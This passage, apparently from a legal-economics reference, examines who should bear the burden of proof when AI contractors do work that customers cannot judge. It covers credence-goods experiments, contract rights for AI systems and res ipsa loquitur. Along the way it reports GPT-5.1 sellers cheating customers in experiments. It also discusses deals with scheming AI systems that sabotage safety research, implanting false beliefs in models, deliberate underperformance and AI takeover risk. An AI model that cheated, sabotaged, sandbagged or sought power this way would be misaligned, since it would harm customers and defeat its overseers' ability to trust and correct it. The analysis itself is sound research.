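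If the same rule applied to the contract review and neither side could prove its case, the customer would get back $10,000. In the example, that would be enough to encourage careful work, as long as customers complained only after bad results. A careful contractor would pay the refund after 25% of its reviews and a careless one after 75%, so careful work would cost $1,500 but save an average of $5,000 in refunds. Any refund above $3,000 would be enough. A smaller refund also gives customers less to gain by rejecting sound work, though some would still be tempted to spend $1,000 on a complaint to get $10,000 back.

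Presumptions can also change the cost of proof. According to Guerra and colleagues, presumptions of negligence in some European countries have led many drivers to install devices such as dashboard cameras, which insurers encourage by offering lower premiums. A presumption against AI contractors might similarly lead them to keep better records, which would make disputes cheaper to resolve. A calculation based only on today's checking costs would leave out this effect.

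### Experiments with sellers whose work customers cannot judge

Economists call a service a *credence good* if its buyers cannot tell, even afterwards, what they needed. A driver whose car works again may never learn whether it needed the expensive repair. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment with 936 students that tested ways to keep sellers of such services honest.

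Each customer had either a small or a large problem, with equal probability, and only the seller could find out which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 points and solved both kinds. A customer whose problem was solved received 10 points minus the price. Customers could instead stay out of the market and keep 1.6 points. Each group played 16 rounds.

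In some groups, the researchers imposed *liability*, which required the seller to solve the problem. In others they imposed *verifiability*, which let the customer see which treatment the seller had provided, so the seller could not provide the cheap one and charge for the expensive one. According to economic theory, either rule should make the market work. With verifiability, sellers should set prices that earn them the same profit on both treatments, so that customers can see sellers have no reason to cheat.

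The table gives the results when the researchers matched customers with sellers at random. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the participants achieved.

| Rule | Customers who bought | Efficiency | Large problems that received the cheap treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Not allowed |
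| Both | 82% | 81% | Not allowed |

In the experiment, liability worked but verifiability did not, because sellers hardly ever chose the prices that would have removed the temptation to cheat. Customers learned from bad experiences, with 57% buying again in the round after a successful treatment but only 32% after a failed one. Without liability, customers would on average have earned more by staying out of the market. Even with neither rule in force, 27% of sellers provided the right treatment throughout.

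Letting customers choose among competing sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but efficiency was still only 13% with neither rule in force. Letting customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before had little effect on efficiency. The prospect of repeat business may therefore be a weak substitute for liability when an AI contractor's customers cannot judge its work.

Verifiability let customers in the experiment see what the seller had done, much as a log would let a customer see how many times the system read each contract. It did not help them much, and they did not know whether what the seller had done was what they needed. A log might be more useful to an adjudicator who could ask an expert what the job required.

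The researchers enforced liability perfectly, so their experiment does not show that a strong presumption would work as well. They removed the option of leaving a problem unsolved, so nobody had to prove anything and no honest seller lost a case. Customers had to pay once they had chosen a seller and could not reject good work. The results show how much a market can gain from perfect enforcement, which is the most a presumption could achieve.

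Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran almost the same market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing both the sellers and the customers. In markets that lasted one round, with neither liability nor verifiability in force, customers refused to buy unless the researchers had told the sellers to maximise the total payoff of both sides. With liability, every customer bought. Under verifiability, customers bought from only some types of seller, and low prices seemed to attract them more than signs of honesty did.

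When the same agents played 16 rounds, almost all the customers started buying as prices fell, but most sellers that had not been told to consider the customer's interests kept cheating. The comparison below comes from markets where sellers competed and customers could not recognise them from earlier rounds.

| Seller | Large problems given the cheap treatment, with neither rule | The same, with verifiability |
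|---|---|---|
| People, in the 2011 experiment | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-5.1 with no stated goal | almost 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to care only about fairness | 2% | under 1% |

Verifiability made people more honest in these markets, but it did not make GPT-5.1 more honest when the model had no stated goal. A single instruction had a far larger effect. This makes it hard for a legislator to choose one strength of presumption, because two contractors using the same model might need very different amounts of legal pressure, depending on instructions the customer never sees.

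The cheating rates are probably a poor guide to how often AI systems cheat in real work. Erlei and Meub told the sellers to act as participants in an experiment and find a strategy. They told those not subject to liability that they had no legal obligation to solve the customer's problem. A model doing a real contract review would seldom see such an instruction. The experiment also used only one model, which is no longer among the newest.

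Disclosing an AI system's hidden instructions might partly replace a strong presumption. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested disclosure in one-round markets with human customers. Human experts could let a language model set their prices and choose their treatments, and in some markets they could also choose the model's goal. Many told it to maximise the total payoff of both sides instead of their own profit. When customers could see the goal, these experts drew business away from selfish competitors, and the market became highly efficient even without liability. The gains disappeared when the goal was hidden. Customers in the experiment could rely on the disclosed goal being the real one, but a customer in an ordinary dispute would need some way to verify it.

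## What changes when the AI system is itself a party

In the example so far, a firm has been the AI contractor. If AI systems could make contracts in their own names, as some scholars propose, the system itself would be the contractor, so it would earn the $20,000 and owe any refund.

### Present law

A Chinese court had to decide whether a chatbot's promise bound anyone. Sixth Tone reports that in June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he challenged the answer, the chatbot generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan, according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*.

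The court dismissed the claim in January 2026. It held that an AI system has no capacity for civil rights, so its output cannot express the intention that a binding promise requires. The law firm Gowling WLG explains that the system could not act as the developer's agent either, and that the judgment is final because neither side appealed.

The customer also had the burden of proof. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports that the court treated the chatbot's output as a service, not a product. Liang therefore had to prove that the developer was at fault and that the error had caused him concrete harm, but he could not show any harm.

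Suppose the AI system in the example had told the customer in a chat that it would refund the fee for any missed clause. A court that followed the Hangzhou reasoning would ignore that promise. The court would still enforce the promise to find 95% of the clauses, because the firm made that one.

### The argument for contract rights

Salib and Goldstein want to change this to protect human safety. They are concerned with future AI systems that are at least as capable as people and have goals that differ from their owners'. An owner would want to switch off or reprogram such a system, and the system would have reason to resist, because either would stop it from achieving its goals.

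They model the conflict as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had. A contract not to fight would not help, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it.

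But courts can enforce small contracts. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the difference this makes with a "goods game" between a buyer and a seller. In the table, the buyer is the customer and the seller is the AI system.

| What happens | Customer and system get, without enforceable contracts | With enforceable contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays, system delivers | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Customer pays, system does not deliver | 0 and 5 | 2 and 2 |
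| System delivers, customer does not pay | 5 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Neither performs | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Without enforceable contracts, each side gains by cheating, so they do not trade and each gets a payoff of 1. With enforceable contracts, a court makes a cheater pay damages, and the cost of the lawsuit leaves both sides with 2. Honest trade gives each side 3, so both keep the agreement.

A successful attack yields far more than one honest trade, but it ends the game, while trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. The numbers are only illustrative, and the model gives later earnings the same value as immediate ones. If the parties valued later earnings less, peace would take more trades to become worthwhile. For trade to continue, people would also need to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people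 might, even if AI systems became better at every task, because a system could gain by leaving its least valuable work to people.

Contract rights alone would not be enough. An AI system would also need property rights, or anybody could take its earnings. It would need the right to sue in tort, or people could threaten to destroy it during negotiations. These rights would also give the law some power over AI systems because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, a system with nothing to lose has no reason to fear a penalty.

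### How often the court has to be right

In the goods game, the court corrects every breach. That simplification is reasonable when a seller delivers nothing, because anyone can see the breach. It is less reasonable for a contract review that looks complete but misses 30 clauses.

Let r be the probability that a cheater has to pay damages. Cheating then brings 2 with probability r and 5 otherwise, an average of

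2r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 3r

Honest trade pays 3, so it is at least as good as cheating only if r is two thirds or more. (This extension of the game, like the ones below, is this reference's own.)

A good court cannot ensure this alone, because r also depends on what happens before the hearing. In the earlier illustration, only 12 of the 20 customers with bad reviews complained. Even if the court had decided all 12 cases correctly and the customers had collected every refund, r would have been 0.6, and cheating would have paid 3.2, slightly more than honesty.

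The calculation also assumes that honest contractors never lose. Suppose customers dispute good work as well as bad, and an honest system that wrongly loses its case gets 0. If the court wrongly condemns good work with probability w, an honest system earns 3 − 3w on average, and r has to exceed w by at least two thirds. A court that is equally accurate about good and bad work would have to be right at least five times out of six. The requirement is stricter still if the system must pay to defend itself in the cases it wins.

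If nobody can meet the burden of proof, r falls to zero for one side's cheating. When the AI system has the burden, a customer can refuse to pay for good work and get a payoff of 5. A system that foresees this will not do the work. When the customer has the burden, the system can deliver bad work and keep the fee, so a sensible customer will not order anything. In both cases the parties stop trading and get 1 each, as they would without contract rights.

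That also weakens the argument about peace. At 1 point a round, trade takes more than 5,000 rounds, instead of 1,667, to earn more than a successful attack would. If courts could not judge its work, an AI system could have every right that Salib and Goldstein propose and still gain little from trade.

Heavier penalties could make up for a low r. If a cheater who lost in court were left with 0 instead of 2, r would only have to be 40%. But an honest contractor that wrongly lost would suffer the heavier penalty too. The parties could also limit themselves to work that is easy to check, for which a high r is realistic.

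### A contractor with no money

Damages deter only a contractor that can pay them. Property rights would let an AI system save money, but a new system would start with no money. A system that had already spent its fee on computing power could lose in court and still keep the full 5 points it gained by cheating.

In the earlier model of the contract review, careful work is worth its price only if a bad result costs the contractor more than $3,000. If the contractor is an AI system that owns less than that and does not care about future business, no rule about proof can give it a reason to work carefully.

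A customer that knows an AI system may be unable to refund its fee will want to withhold the fee until somebody has checked the work. The system would then have to sue for its money, which would normally give it the burden of proof. But a system that cannot refund $20,000 may also be unable to spend $3,000 on proving that its work was good, in which case the customer gets good work for nothing. Requiring the system to hold a minimum sum, or to have somebody guarantee its debts, would be better than adjusting the burden of proof.

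An AI system might not respond to losing money the way a person would. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks instead of deceiving them. In one version, they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money had no more effect than offering a chance to raise objections with Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic. If this holds for other systems, a $20,000 judgment might deter a company much more than it would deter the AI system the company runs.

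### A customer that controls the contractor

The customer might run the AI system on its own computers, keep the system's records or be able to retrain it. Nobody has that kind of power over a human contractor. Salib and Goldstein note that an AI system's owner can now forbid it to make bargains, take its earnings and delete it. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, an essay on making deals with AI systems that do not share human goals, adds that developers can show a system fake evidence or train it to believe falsehoods.

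The customer's control over the logs and the system is a reason to give the customer the burden of proof. Under Hay and Spier's formula, a customer that held the records of the contract review should have the burden anyway. If the system had the burden, the customer could also cheat it by deleting the logs or altering the system, then demanding a refund that the system had no means of resisting.

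But a customer may have every file that the system produced and still not know whether the system did its best, especially if the system reasons in a form that people cannot read. If the customer had to prove from such records that the work was deliberately poor, the system could do poor work on purpose without consequence. A narrower rule would make the customer prove only facts within its control, such as that it supplied all the contracts, preserved the logs and did not alter the system during the job. Alternatively, an independent host could run the system, so that neither party controls the evidence.

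### Many copies with one reputation

Thousands of copies of an AI system may work for different customers at the same time. If customers regard the copies as one contractor, all of them could lose business when one is proven to have done bad work. The system would then have far more than $20,000 at stake in the contract review, which is a reason to leave the burden of proof on the customer. If the system had the burden, it might pay more than its fee to settle a baseless complaint and avoid a ruling that would drive away other customers.

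However, the laboratory markets described earlier suggest that reputation does little to discourage bad work that customers never discover. The copies may also behave differently. Transformer points out that a deal with one copy might not bind the rest, and *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* discusses systems that seem to pursue different goals under different prompts. If the law treated each copy as a separate contractor, a copy could pass its earnings to another before the customer sued.

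Having many copies does make testing the system cheaper per job. Paying lawyers $100,000 to test it would make no sense for a single $20,000 job, but spread over 1,000 jobs the test costs $100 for each. A legislator could therefore reasonably require the system to produce results from such a test whenever a customer challenged its work. The burden of persuasion could stay with the customer, since the results would show how well the system usually performs and not how well it did this particular review.

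### What the system reports about its own work

A human contractor can describe how a job went, and the other side's lawyer can cross-examine them. An AI system can also answer questions about a job, but its answers may be false even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, developers can already give models plausible false beliefs by training them on tens of thousands of invented documents. A customer with access to the system's training could make it confess to careless work it never did. A developer that wanted the system to win could make it deny careless work that it had done.

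If an AI system's testimony is unreliable, that is a reason to give the burden of persuasion to the customer rather than the system. When the adjudicator ignores everything the system reports and there is no other evidence, a system with the burden always loses, so customers can safely reject good work.

A customer could object that only the system can arrange for reliable evidence before the job starts, for example by having an independent firm record each run. That is a good reason to give the system a burden of production limited to such records, but not to make it lose every case that the records fail to settle.

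An adjudicator can also test an AI witness in ways that would not work on a person. Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* recommends checking whether a model responds consistently to very different prompts, including some that suggest the questioner hopes for a particular answer. An adjudicator could ask many copies about the contract review, varying the prompts like this. Inconsistent answers would be a good reason to disregard the testimony, but consistent ones would prove little, since every copy could have the same false belief.

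### Human adjudicators

Human judges and arbitrators may favour human customers. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives several reasons why people might be slow to defend an AI system's property: they may not think its interests matter, they may not fear that their own property will be next, and they may not expect to lose much future trade.

Suppose an adjudicator decides correctly in 90% of cases where the customer deserves to win but only 50% of cases where the system does. The system then gets 2.3 from cheating (5 − 3 × 0.9), so it works honestly. The customer gets 3.5 from cheating (5 − 3 × 0.5), so the customer refuses to pay for good work. Putting the burden of proof on the customer would correct some of this, because the system would win the cases the adjudicator could not decide.

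Changing the burden of persuasion would not correct all of the bias against an AI system, since the burden has no effect on an adjudicator who is biased but feels certain. The bias could also favor the AI system if it could produce large amounts of persuasive argument at almost no cost. Hiding the contractor's identity would address both problems better than changing the burden. Whoever judged the work would often not need to know whether a person or an AI system had done it, as in METR's study of software.

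Bias against an AI party may also be less serious than it sounds. Courts already enforce contracts for corporations, which are not human either, and Salib and Goldstein use them as a precedent. But corporations have human owners and employees, with whom a judge may sympathise.

### Proposals for paying AI systems

Some AI safety researchers have proposed ways to make deals with AI systems without giving them new legal rights. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris consider an AI system that secretly works against its developer but is too weak to take control. The developer would offer it payment to stop sabotaging safety research, report security flaws or reveal how it had been misbehaving. Because the system could not make a contract, a foundation with human trustees would make one on its behalf and hold the money for purposes the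 system chose.

The developer might not know for years whether the system had kept its side of the deal. Redwood Research therefore suggests delaying most of the decision. The developer would keep the system's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour), along with its important conversations and records of its actions. Later researchers with better tools could look for sabotage or for ideas that the system had held back. The foundation would release part of the money as people confirmed part of the work, and would invest most of the rest until a full investigation was possible.

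Waiting could also make the dispute over the contract review worth resolving. If a trusted re-review cost $100,000 now but $1,000 in five years, neither side would pay for it today, but either might later. In the meantime, the AI system would bear most of the risk, because it would not be paid until somebody verified its work, and verification would depend on records kept by the developer, which would owe the payment. Redwood Research acknowledges that delay does not suit a system that strongly prefers to use its resources immediately.

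A system that expects to be cheated will also charge more. If it expects to collect only half of its fees, it must double them to earn the same expected income, and some customers will no longer find the work worth buying. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends starting with deals in which people can soon verify what the system provides and pay for it irreversibly. Evidence of misbehaviour suits such deals because it is usually easy to check once revealed. High-quality safety research does not suit them because it is hard to verify, and a promise never to seize control is even harder to verify.

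The essay also considers whether the mere possibility of a later check would keep a system honest. In the goods game, the system's behavior depends on its own estimate of r, so a system that overestimated its chance of being caught would behave well even if nobody could check its work. But a system that knows enough about AI research to trust the offer probably also knows which of its work people cannot check.

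*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* compares several ways to set the payment. Finnveden considers paying for labour the worst, because most of the benefit would come from a few pieces of information rather than continuing work. Paying for results requires an estimate of what would have happened without the system's help. Under a third scheme, the developer would pay enough that the system did not regret helping. A ruthless system would then earn more than a considerate one, because it would have given up more by cooperating. A system might even have reason to make its goals more aggressive to raise its payment.

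Customers of ordinary services also have trouble judging work by its results. The supplier whose clause the review missed might have left anyway, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the review had found the clause. Finnveden prefers to negotiate terms in advance where possible, which in the contract review would mean basing payment on the share of clauses found. He adds that a developer could make some payments depend on facts that people will only be able to establish with future technology, such as whether the system tried its best.

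Payment can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to expose. Transformer gives the example of offering a system $5,000 for each piece of evidence that it has schemed in the past. The system could then scheme more and keep the evidence to sell.

### Objections to contract rights

Researchers who favour deals disagree about whether AI systems need legal rights to make them. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals, told Transformer that a system only has to act as if it can make one. She thinks legal rights would make deals easier to enforce over time but are not strictly necessary. For the contract review, a foundation or a company could hold the rights and sue over an unpaid fee.

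A more serious worry is that AI systems could use their earnings to gain power. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* warns that a payment could help a system take over the company that made it. Salib and Goldstein consider this risk smaller than it appears, because a system that profits from trade has a reason to keep trading. That reason is weaker when no court can judge the quality of the work.

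The customer may object on more practical grounds, because it would lose its claim against a firm that has money and a business to protect if the AI system replaced the firm in the contract. A legislature could give the system contract rights and still make the firm guarantee any refund. The firm would then probably insist on approving what the system promised, much as it decides today which promises to make.

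## Inferring bad work from a bad outcome

The customer in the example can easily prove that the review missed a contract and that the supplier used the clause in that contract to leave. Tort law, which covers negligence and other civil wrongs, has a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself") for people who have suffered harm but cannot show exactly what the other side did wrong. It lets an adjudicator infer fault from an outcome that rarely happens without fault.

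### The doctrine and its conditions

In 1863, a man named Byrne was walking past a flour dealer's shop in Liverpool when a barrel fell from an upstairs window and knocked him down. He did not know why it had fallen, and the dealer, Boadle, argued that Byrne could not win without direct evidence of negligence. The court disagreed. Chief Baron Pollock said that in some cases the accident is itself evidence of negligence, and that this seemed to be one of them.

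Kahn and Lopatka (2020), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur*, describe how American courts turned this idea into a rule with three conditions. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily does not happen unless somebody was negligent. The defendant must have had exclusive control of whatever caused it. The injured person must not have caused the accident through any voluntary action.

Exclusive control is a hard condition to apply to AI work. In the example, the AI contractor ran the system, but another company may have built the underlying model, and the customer supplied the scanned contracts. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, drops control as a separate condition. Under section 17, the adjudicator may infer negligence if this type of accident ordinarily results from negligence by a certain class of people, and the defendant is the relevant member of that class.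 For a missed clause, the class might be firms that sell contract reviews.

The doctrine also means that the injured person does not have to identify which precaution the defendant skipped. Kahn and Lopatka imagine an accident with three possible causes, each a different careless omission with a 30% probability. In the contract review, these might be failing to test the system on similar contracts, ignoring a warning that some files had not opened, and using the wrong settings. The customer cannot prove that any one of them probably caused the miss. Yet there is a 90% chance that the contractor was careless in some way, and it would escape liability if the customer had to prove a specific omission.

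### Three possible effects

Courts disagree about what happens once a plaintiff has met the conditions. In most American states, the adjudicator may infer negligence but does not have to. Some states treat the doctrine as a presumption that shifts the burden of production to the defendant. Very few shift the burden of persuasion. The table applies each version to the contract review, assuming that the missed contract meets the conditions.

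| Effect of the doctrine | The AI contractor offers no evidence | The adjudicator is undecided after hearing both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Permits an inference | Either side may win | Customer loses |
| Shifts the burden of production | Customer wins | Customer loses |
| Shifts the burden of persuasion | Customer wins | Customer wins |

The best version depends on its purpose. Kahn and Lopatka think a presumption makes sense if the aim is to get information from a defendant who has it, because a defendant who stays silent then loses the case. If the aim is to decide accurately from whatever evidence exists, they prefer a permitted inference.

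Kahn and Lopatka also doubt that res ipsa loquitur adds anything useful, since American judges already tell juries that they may rely on circumstantial evidence. To test this, they gave people three invented cases and told some of them about the doctrine in addition to giving the standard instructions. Those people found for the plaintiff more often in two of the three cases, but the results were inconclusive. They found no evidence that the extra instruction reduced confusion.

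### Defendants who alone know what happened

In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with a pain near his shoulder that developed into paralysis. He had been unconscious and could not say who had hurt him, so he sued the doctors and nurses who had looked after him. The California Supreme Court held that everyone who had controlled his body or the instruments while he was unconscious could be required to explain what they had done. At a new trial, the staff who had been present testified that they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury, but the judge still found against them.

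A customer knows about as little of what happens while an AI system runs as the unconscious patient in *Ybarra* knew of his surgery. If the AI contractor used one company's model on another company's servers, each of the three could blame the others, and under the reasoning in *Ybarra* all of them would have to explain what they did. A developer that had supplied a sound model could also have to pay for the contractor's misuse of it.

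This way of extracting information works only if the defendants have some. An AI contractor may know no more than the customer about why its system overlooked a clause. It can produce its logs and settings, but a plaintiff can now usually obtain those through discovery. Kahn and Lopatka say discovery has removed much of the original reason for the doctrine. Most courts no longer require the defendant to know more than the plaintiff. For example, if a car crashes on an empty road and kills both driver and passenger, the passenger's family can still rely on the doctrine in the courts that Kahn and Lopatka find most persuasive.

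### Using the same reasoning in a contract claim

Res ipsa loquitur is a tort doctrine, and the customer's claim is mainly a contract claim. In many American states, a customer that has lost only money usually cannot sue the other party to the contract for negligence, so the doctrine may be unavailable.

The doctrine's reasoning still applies if the AI contractor promised to take reasonable care, because the adjudicator then has to answer the same question as in a negligence case. An adjudicator can draw inferences from circumstantial evidence in any civil dispute. If a state attaches a formal presumption to the doctrine, that presumption may not carry over to contract claims. A legislator who wanted one for contracts would probably have to write it into law.

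If the contractor promised a result, the customer does not need to infer carelessness. If the claim is about honesty, a bad outcome proves little unless it contradicts the contractor's report. For example, if the contractor reported that the system had read every contract twice, but the missed contract was in a file the system could not open, the report was false.

### How much one missed contract proves

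Courts usually state the probability condition misleadingly, by asking whether the accident ordinarily happens without negligence. Kahn and Lopatka give the example of an operation that paralyses 10% of patients even when done carefully. Paralysis ordinarily does not follow careful surgery, so a court that asked only this question could blame a surgeon who was unlucky. The court should ask whether more of the paralysed patients had careless surgeons than careful ones.

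Kahn and Lopatka treat two questions as equivalent: whether surgery was probably careless if the patient was paralyzed afterward, and whether paralysis is more likely after careless surgery than after careful surgery. The answers can differ, because the first also depends on how common careless surgery is.

Bayes' rule combines how often careful and careless work each lead to a bad outcome with how common careless work is. Suppose that a careful contract review misses a relevant contract 5% of the time, that a careless one misses it 30% of the time, and that one review in five is careless. If one relevant contract is checked in each of 1,000 reviews, the 200 careless reviews miss 60 and the 800 careful reviews miss 40. Careless reviews account for 60 of the 100 misses, so a review that missed the checked contract has a 60% chance of being careless.

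If only one review in ten is careless, the 100 careless reviews miss 30 contracts and the 900 careful ones miss 45. The chance that a missed contract came from a careless review is then 30 out of 75, or 40%. Under the preponderance standard, the same missed contract would prove carelessness in the first case but not in the second. Measured defect rates for AI work vary by much more than this.

The 20% here is the share of reviews that are careless, not the defect rate used earlier. They differ because even a careful review can fail to meet the 95% promise through bad luck.

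Even experienced judges can get this kind of calculation wrong. *Inside the Judicial Mind* tested 167 US federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgement. One was the inverse fallacy, which in this example would mean confusing the chance that a careless review misses a contract (30%) with the chance that a review that missed one was careless (60%). The judges seemed somewhat less prone to this error than other people, but the fallacy still significantly affected their decisions.

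### Misses that the customer went looking for

The 60% figure assumes that the customer did not choose the contract because the review had missed it. With 200 relevant contracts, a careful review has only about a 1 in 28,500 chance of finding them all. A customer that keeps reading until it finds a miss will therefore almost certainly find one, however careful the contractor was. A miss found this way leaves the chance of carelessness at about 20%.

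A miss is much better evidence when events bring it to light. If one supplier leaves for reasons of its own, and the review missed that supplier's contract, the calculation that gave 60% applies. But the customer must also mention any departing suppliers whose contracts the review got right. Suppose five suppliers used their clauses to leave, and the review had flagged four of them. With one miss in five, the chance that the review was careless is only 31%. If the customer mentioned only the miss, its case would look about twice as strong as it was.

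The supplier may also have been able to leave only because the review missed its contract. If the company had known about the clause, it might have persuaded the supplier before the sale to stay. The adjudicator should then ask how often a surprise like this follows careful and careless reviews. In the earlier model of presumptions, the assumed rates were 25% for careful reviews and 75% for careless ones. If one review in five is careless, those rates give a 43% chance of carelessness, which is not enough to win. If such surprises were very rare, the chance would again be close to 60%, because a careless review misses six times as many contracts that could cause one.

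A customer that searches for errors can still produce good evidence by counting them in a random sample. If a lawyer reads 600 randomly chosen contracts that the review did not flag, the lawyer should find one or two misses on average if the review was careful, and about nine if it was careless. An adjudicator should always ask how the customer found the miss and how many contracts it read to do so. These questions will matter more as customers use AI systems to look for errors, since a search that once took a lawyer weeks may soon cost a few dollars.

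### Harm with other explanations

In June 2026, the Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, refused to apply the doctrine to a case about airline uniforms (*Zurbriggen v. Twin Hill Acquisition, Inc*, FindLaw). After American Airlines introduced uniforms made by Twin Hill, hundreds of employees complained of rashes, itchy eyes, allergic reactions and other symptoms. Laboratory and government tests found no chemicals at levels likely to explain the complaints. The trial court excluded the employees' two expert witnesses because their methods were unreliable, which left the symptoms as the employees' only evidence that the uniforms had harmed them.

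The employees relied partly on an Illinois rule for defective products, from a case in which a car's brakes had failed. Under that rule, the driver does not have to identify the defect, because brakes do not normally fail without one. (New European Union product liability rules contain a similar presumption for obvious malfunctions.) The Seventh Circuit held that the rule did not apply to the uniforms, because they had not broken or malfunctioned, and the employees whose cases it considered had different medical conditions and different theories about what had harmed them. The ordinary version of res ipsa loquitur also failed, partly because Twin Hill had lost control of the uniforms. Many factories had made them, several intermediaries had shipped them, and employees had worn and washed many of them before the tests.

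Bott (2026) reports in *7th Circ. Wary To Infer American Airlines Uniforms Were Toxic* that one judge at the February hearing suggested the employees' reading of the law would allow plaintiffs to say "to heck with the experts". In *When the Thing Does Not Speak*, a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, Dennis (2026) welcomes the ruling and warns that a broader doctrine would let people avoid proving what caused their injuries.

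The missed contract clause is more like the brakes, because anyone can read the clause and see that the review did not flag it. A customer that followed an AI system's advice and then saw its sales fall is in much the same position as the airline's employees, because sales fall for many reasons.

The same court had rejected another claim five days earlier because control was shared. Wisconsin Law Journal's *Negligence-Doctrine of Res Ipsa Loquitur* (2026) summarises the case of a man who took a bottle from a pharmacy's cooler and was injured when many other bottles fell on him. Outside vendors stocked most of the cooler and removed the shelves once a year to clean them. The court held that he had not shown the pharmacy was more likely than not responsible. An AI contractor could similarly argue that the fault may lie with the developer of its model or with the customer's scans. In *Ybarra*,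 the court allowed the inference despite shared control, but the patient there was unconscious and in the care of everyone he sued.

### Accidents involving robots

Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, is probably the strongest supporter of using the doctrine for AI. Casey argues that negligence law can cope with self-driving cars even if nobody can find the mistake in millions of lines of code, which many legal scholars had denied. Byrne could not see into the warehouse either, and courts have applied res ipsa loquitur to accidents involving lifts and an airliner's autopilot without reading any software.

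Casey adds that robots often provide better evidence than people do, because self-driving cars record their surroundings in detail. Between 2014 and September 2018, companies testing such cars in California reported at least 120 accidents, 86 of them while the car was driving itself. Investigators assigned fault without examining the software, and blamed the automated system in only two of the 86. Casey concedes that none of these decisions formally used res ipsa loquitur.

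Whether a bad outcome suggests bad work depends partly on what the adjudicator thinks a careful system could have done. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian at night in 2018, the local police chief at first thought Uber was not at fault, because the woman had stepped out of the shadows and no human driver could have reacted in time. But the car had sensors that worked in the dark. Casey therefore warns against judging a robot by whether a person could have avoided the accident.

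His argument is less convincing for a contract review. A crash record shows how the car and everything around it moved, and traffic laws help define careful driving. The log of a contract review may show that the system opened a contract and gave it a low score, but not whether the contractor had tested the system properly. There is also no long history of cases about how many clauses a careful review may miss.

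Another objection is that the doctrine leaves too much to the judge's discretion. English medical cases show how unpredictable it can be. In *Ratcliffe v Plymouth and Torbay Health Authority* (1998), one appeal judge thought the doctrine was usually no longer useful once both sides had called experts. In *Thomas v Curley* (2013), a patient's bile duct was injured during an operation described as uncomplicated, away from where the surgeon had been working. The Court of Appeal held that this required an explanation and upheld a finding of negligence, but said its reasoning had nothing to do with res ipsa loquitur. Canada's Supreme Court has declared the doctrine expired.

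A customer therefore cannot easily predict whether an adjudicator will draw the inference. Judges may reserve it for shocking errors, which would not help people whose AI contractors did ordinary bad work. In a small dispute, the uncertainty alone may stop an honest customer from suing. A legislator could reduce that uncertainty by listing the outcomes that justify an inference, though contractors would then have a reason to guard against those outcomes and neglect the rest.

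More recent work supports Casey's broader view. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that courts can often decide liability without knowing how an AI system reached its decision, because they can ask whether the defendant behaved reasonably or whether the product's design was defective. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, also defends the ordinary rules of negligence and product liability, and opposes strict liability for all AI harms. Abraham and Sharkey think the harder problem is whether one rule should cover every use of AI, and they favour different rules for different uses. It seems sensible to vary the rules for inferring bad work from a bad outcome too, because only some kinds of AI work fail in ways that reveal carelessness.

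### Invented citations and failed forecasts

In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government. The report, which cost about A$440,000, examined a computer system that helps penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. A university researcher noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist, and it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI model for part of the work.

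An invented source is strong evidence of carelessness because anyone who looks for the source will find that it does not exist. Suppose that one careful report in 1,000 contains an invented source, compared with one careless report in ten. Even if only 10% of reports are careless, finding an invented source raises the chance of carelessness to about 92%. This holds even if somebody went looking for an invented source, because a thorough search of a careful report would almost never find one. The check is also cheap enough for a customer with a small claim.

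The inference applies only to the part of the work that the contractor failed to check. The Australian government said the corrections did not change the report's recommendations, and a careless footnote does not prove that the analysis was wrong. A partial refund like Deloitte's is safer than letting a customer refuse the whole fee over one invented source, because customers could then use a minor fault to get useful work for nothing.

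A forecast that proves wrong is much harder to interpret, as with the bankruptcy estimates discussed earlier. Suppose the AI system gives each of 50 suppliers a 10% chance of failing within a year. If the forecasts are sound and the suppliers fail independently of one another, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one will fail, so one bankruptcy is no sign of bad work. If 15 failed rather than the expected five, the customer would have a much better case, though the contractor might still show that a recession had hit all the suppliers at once.

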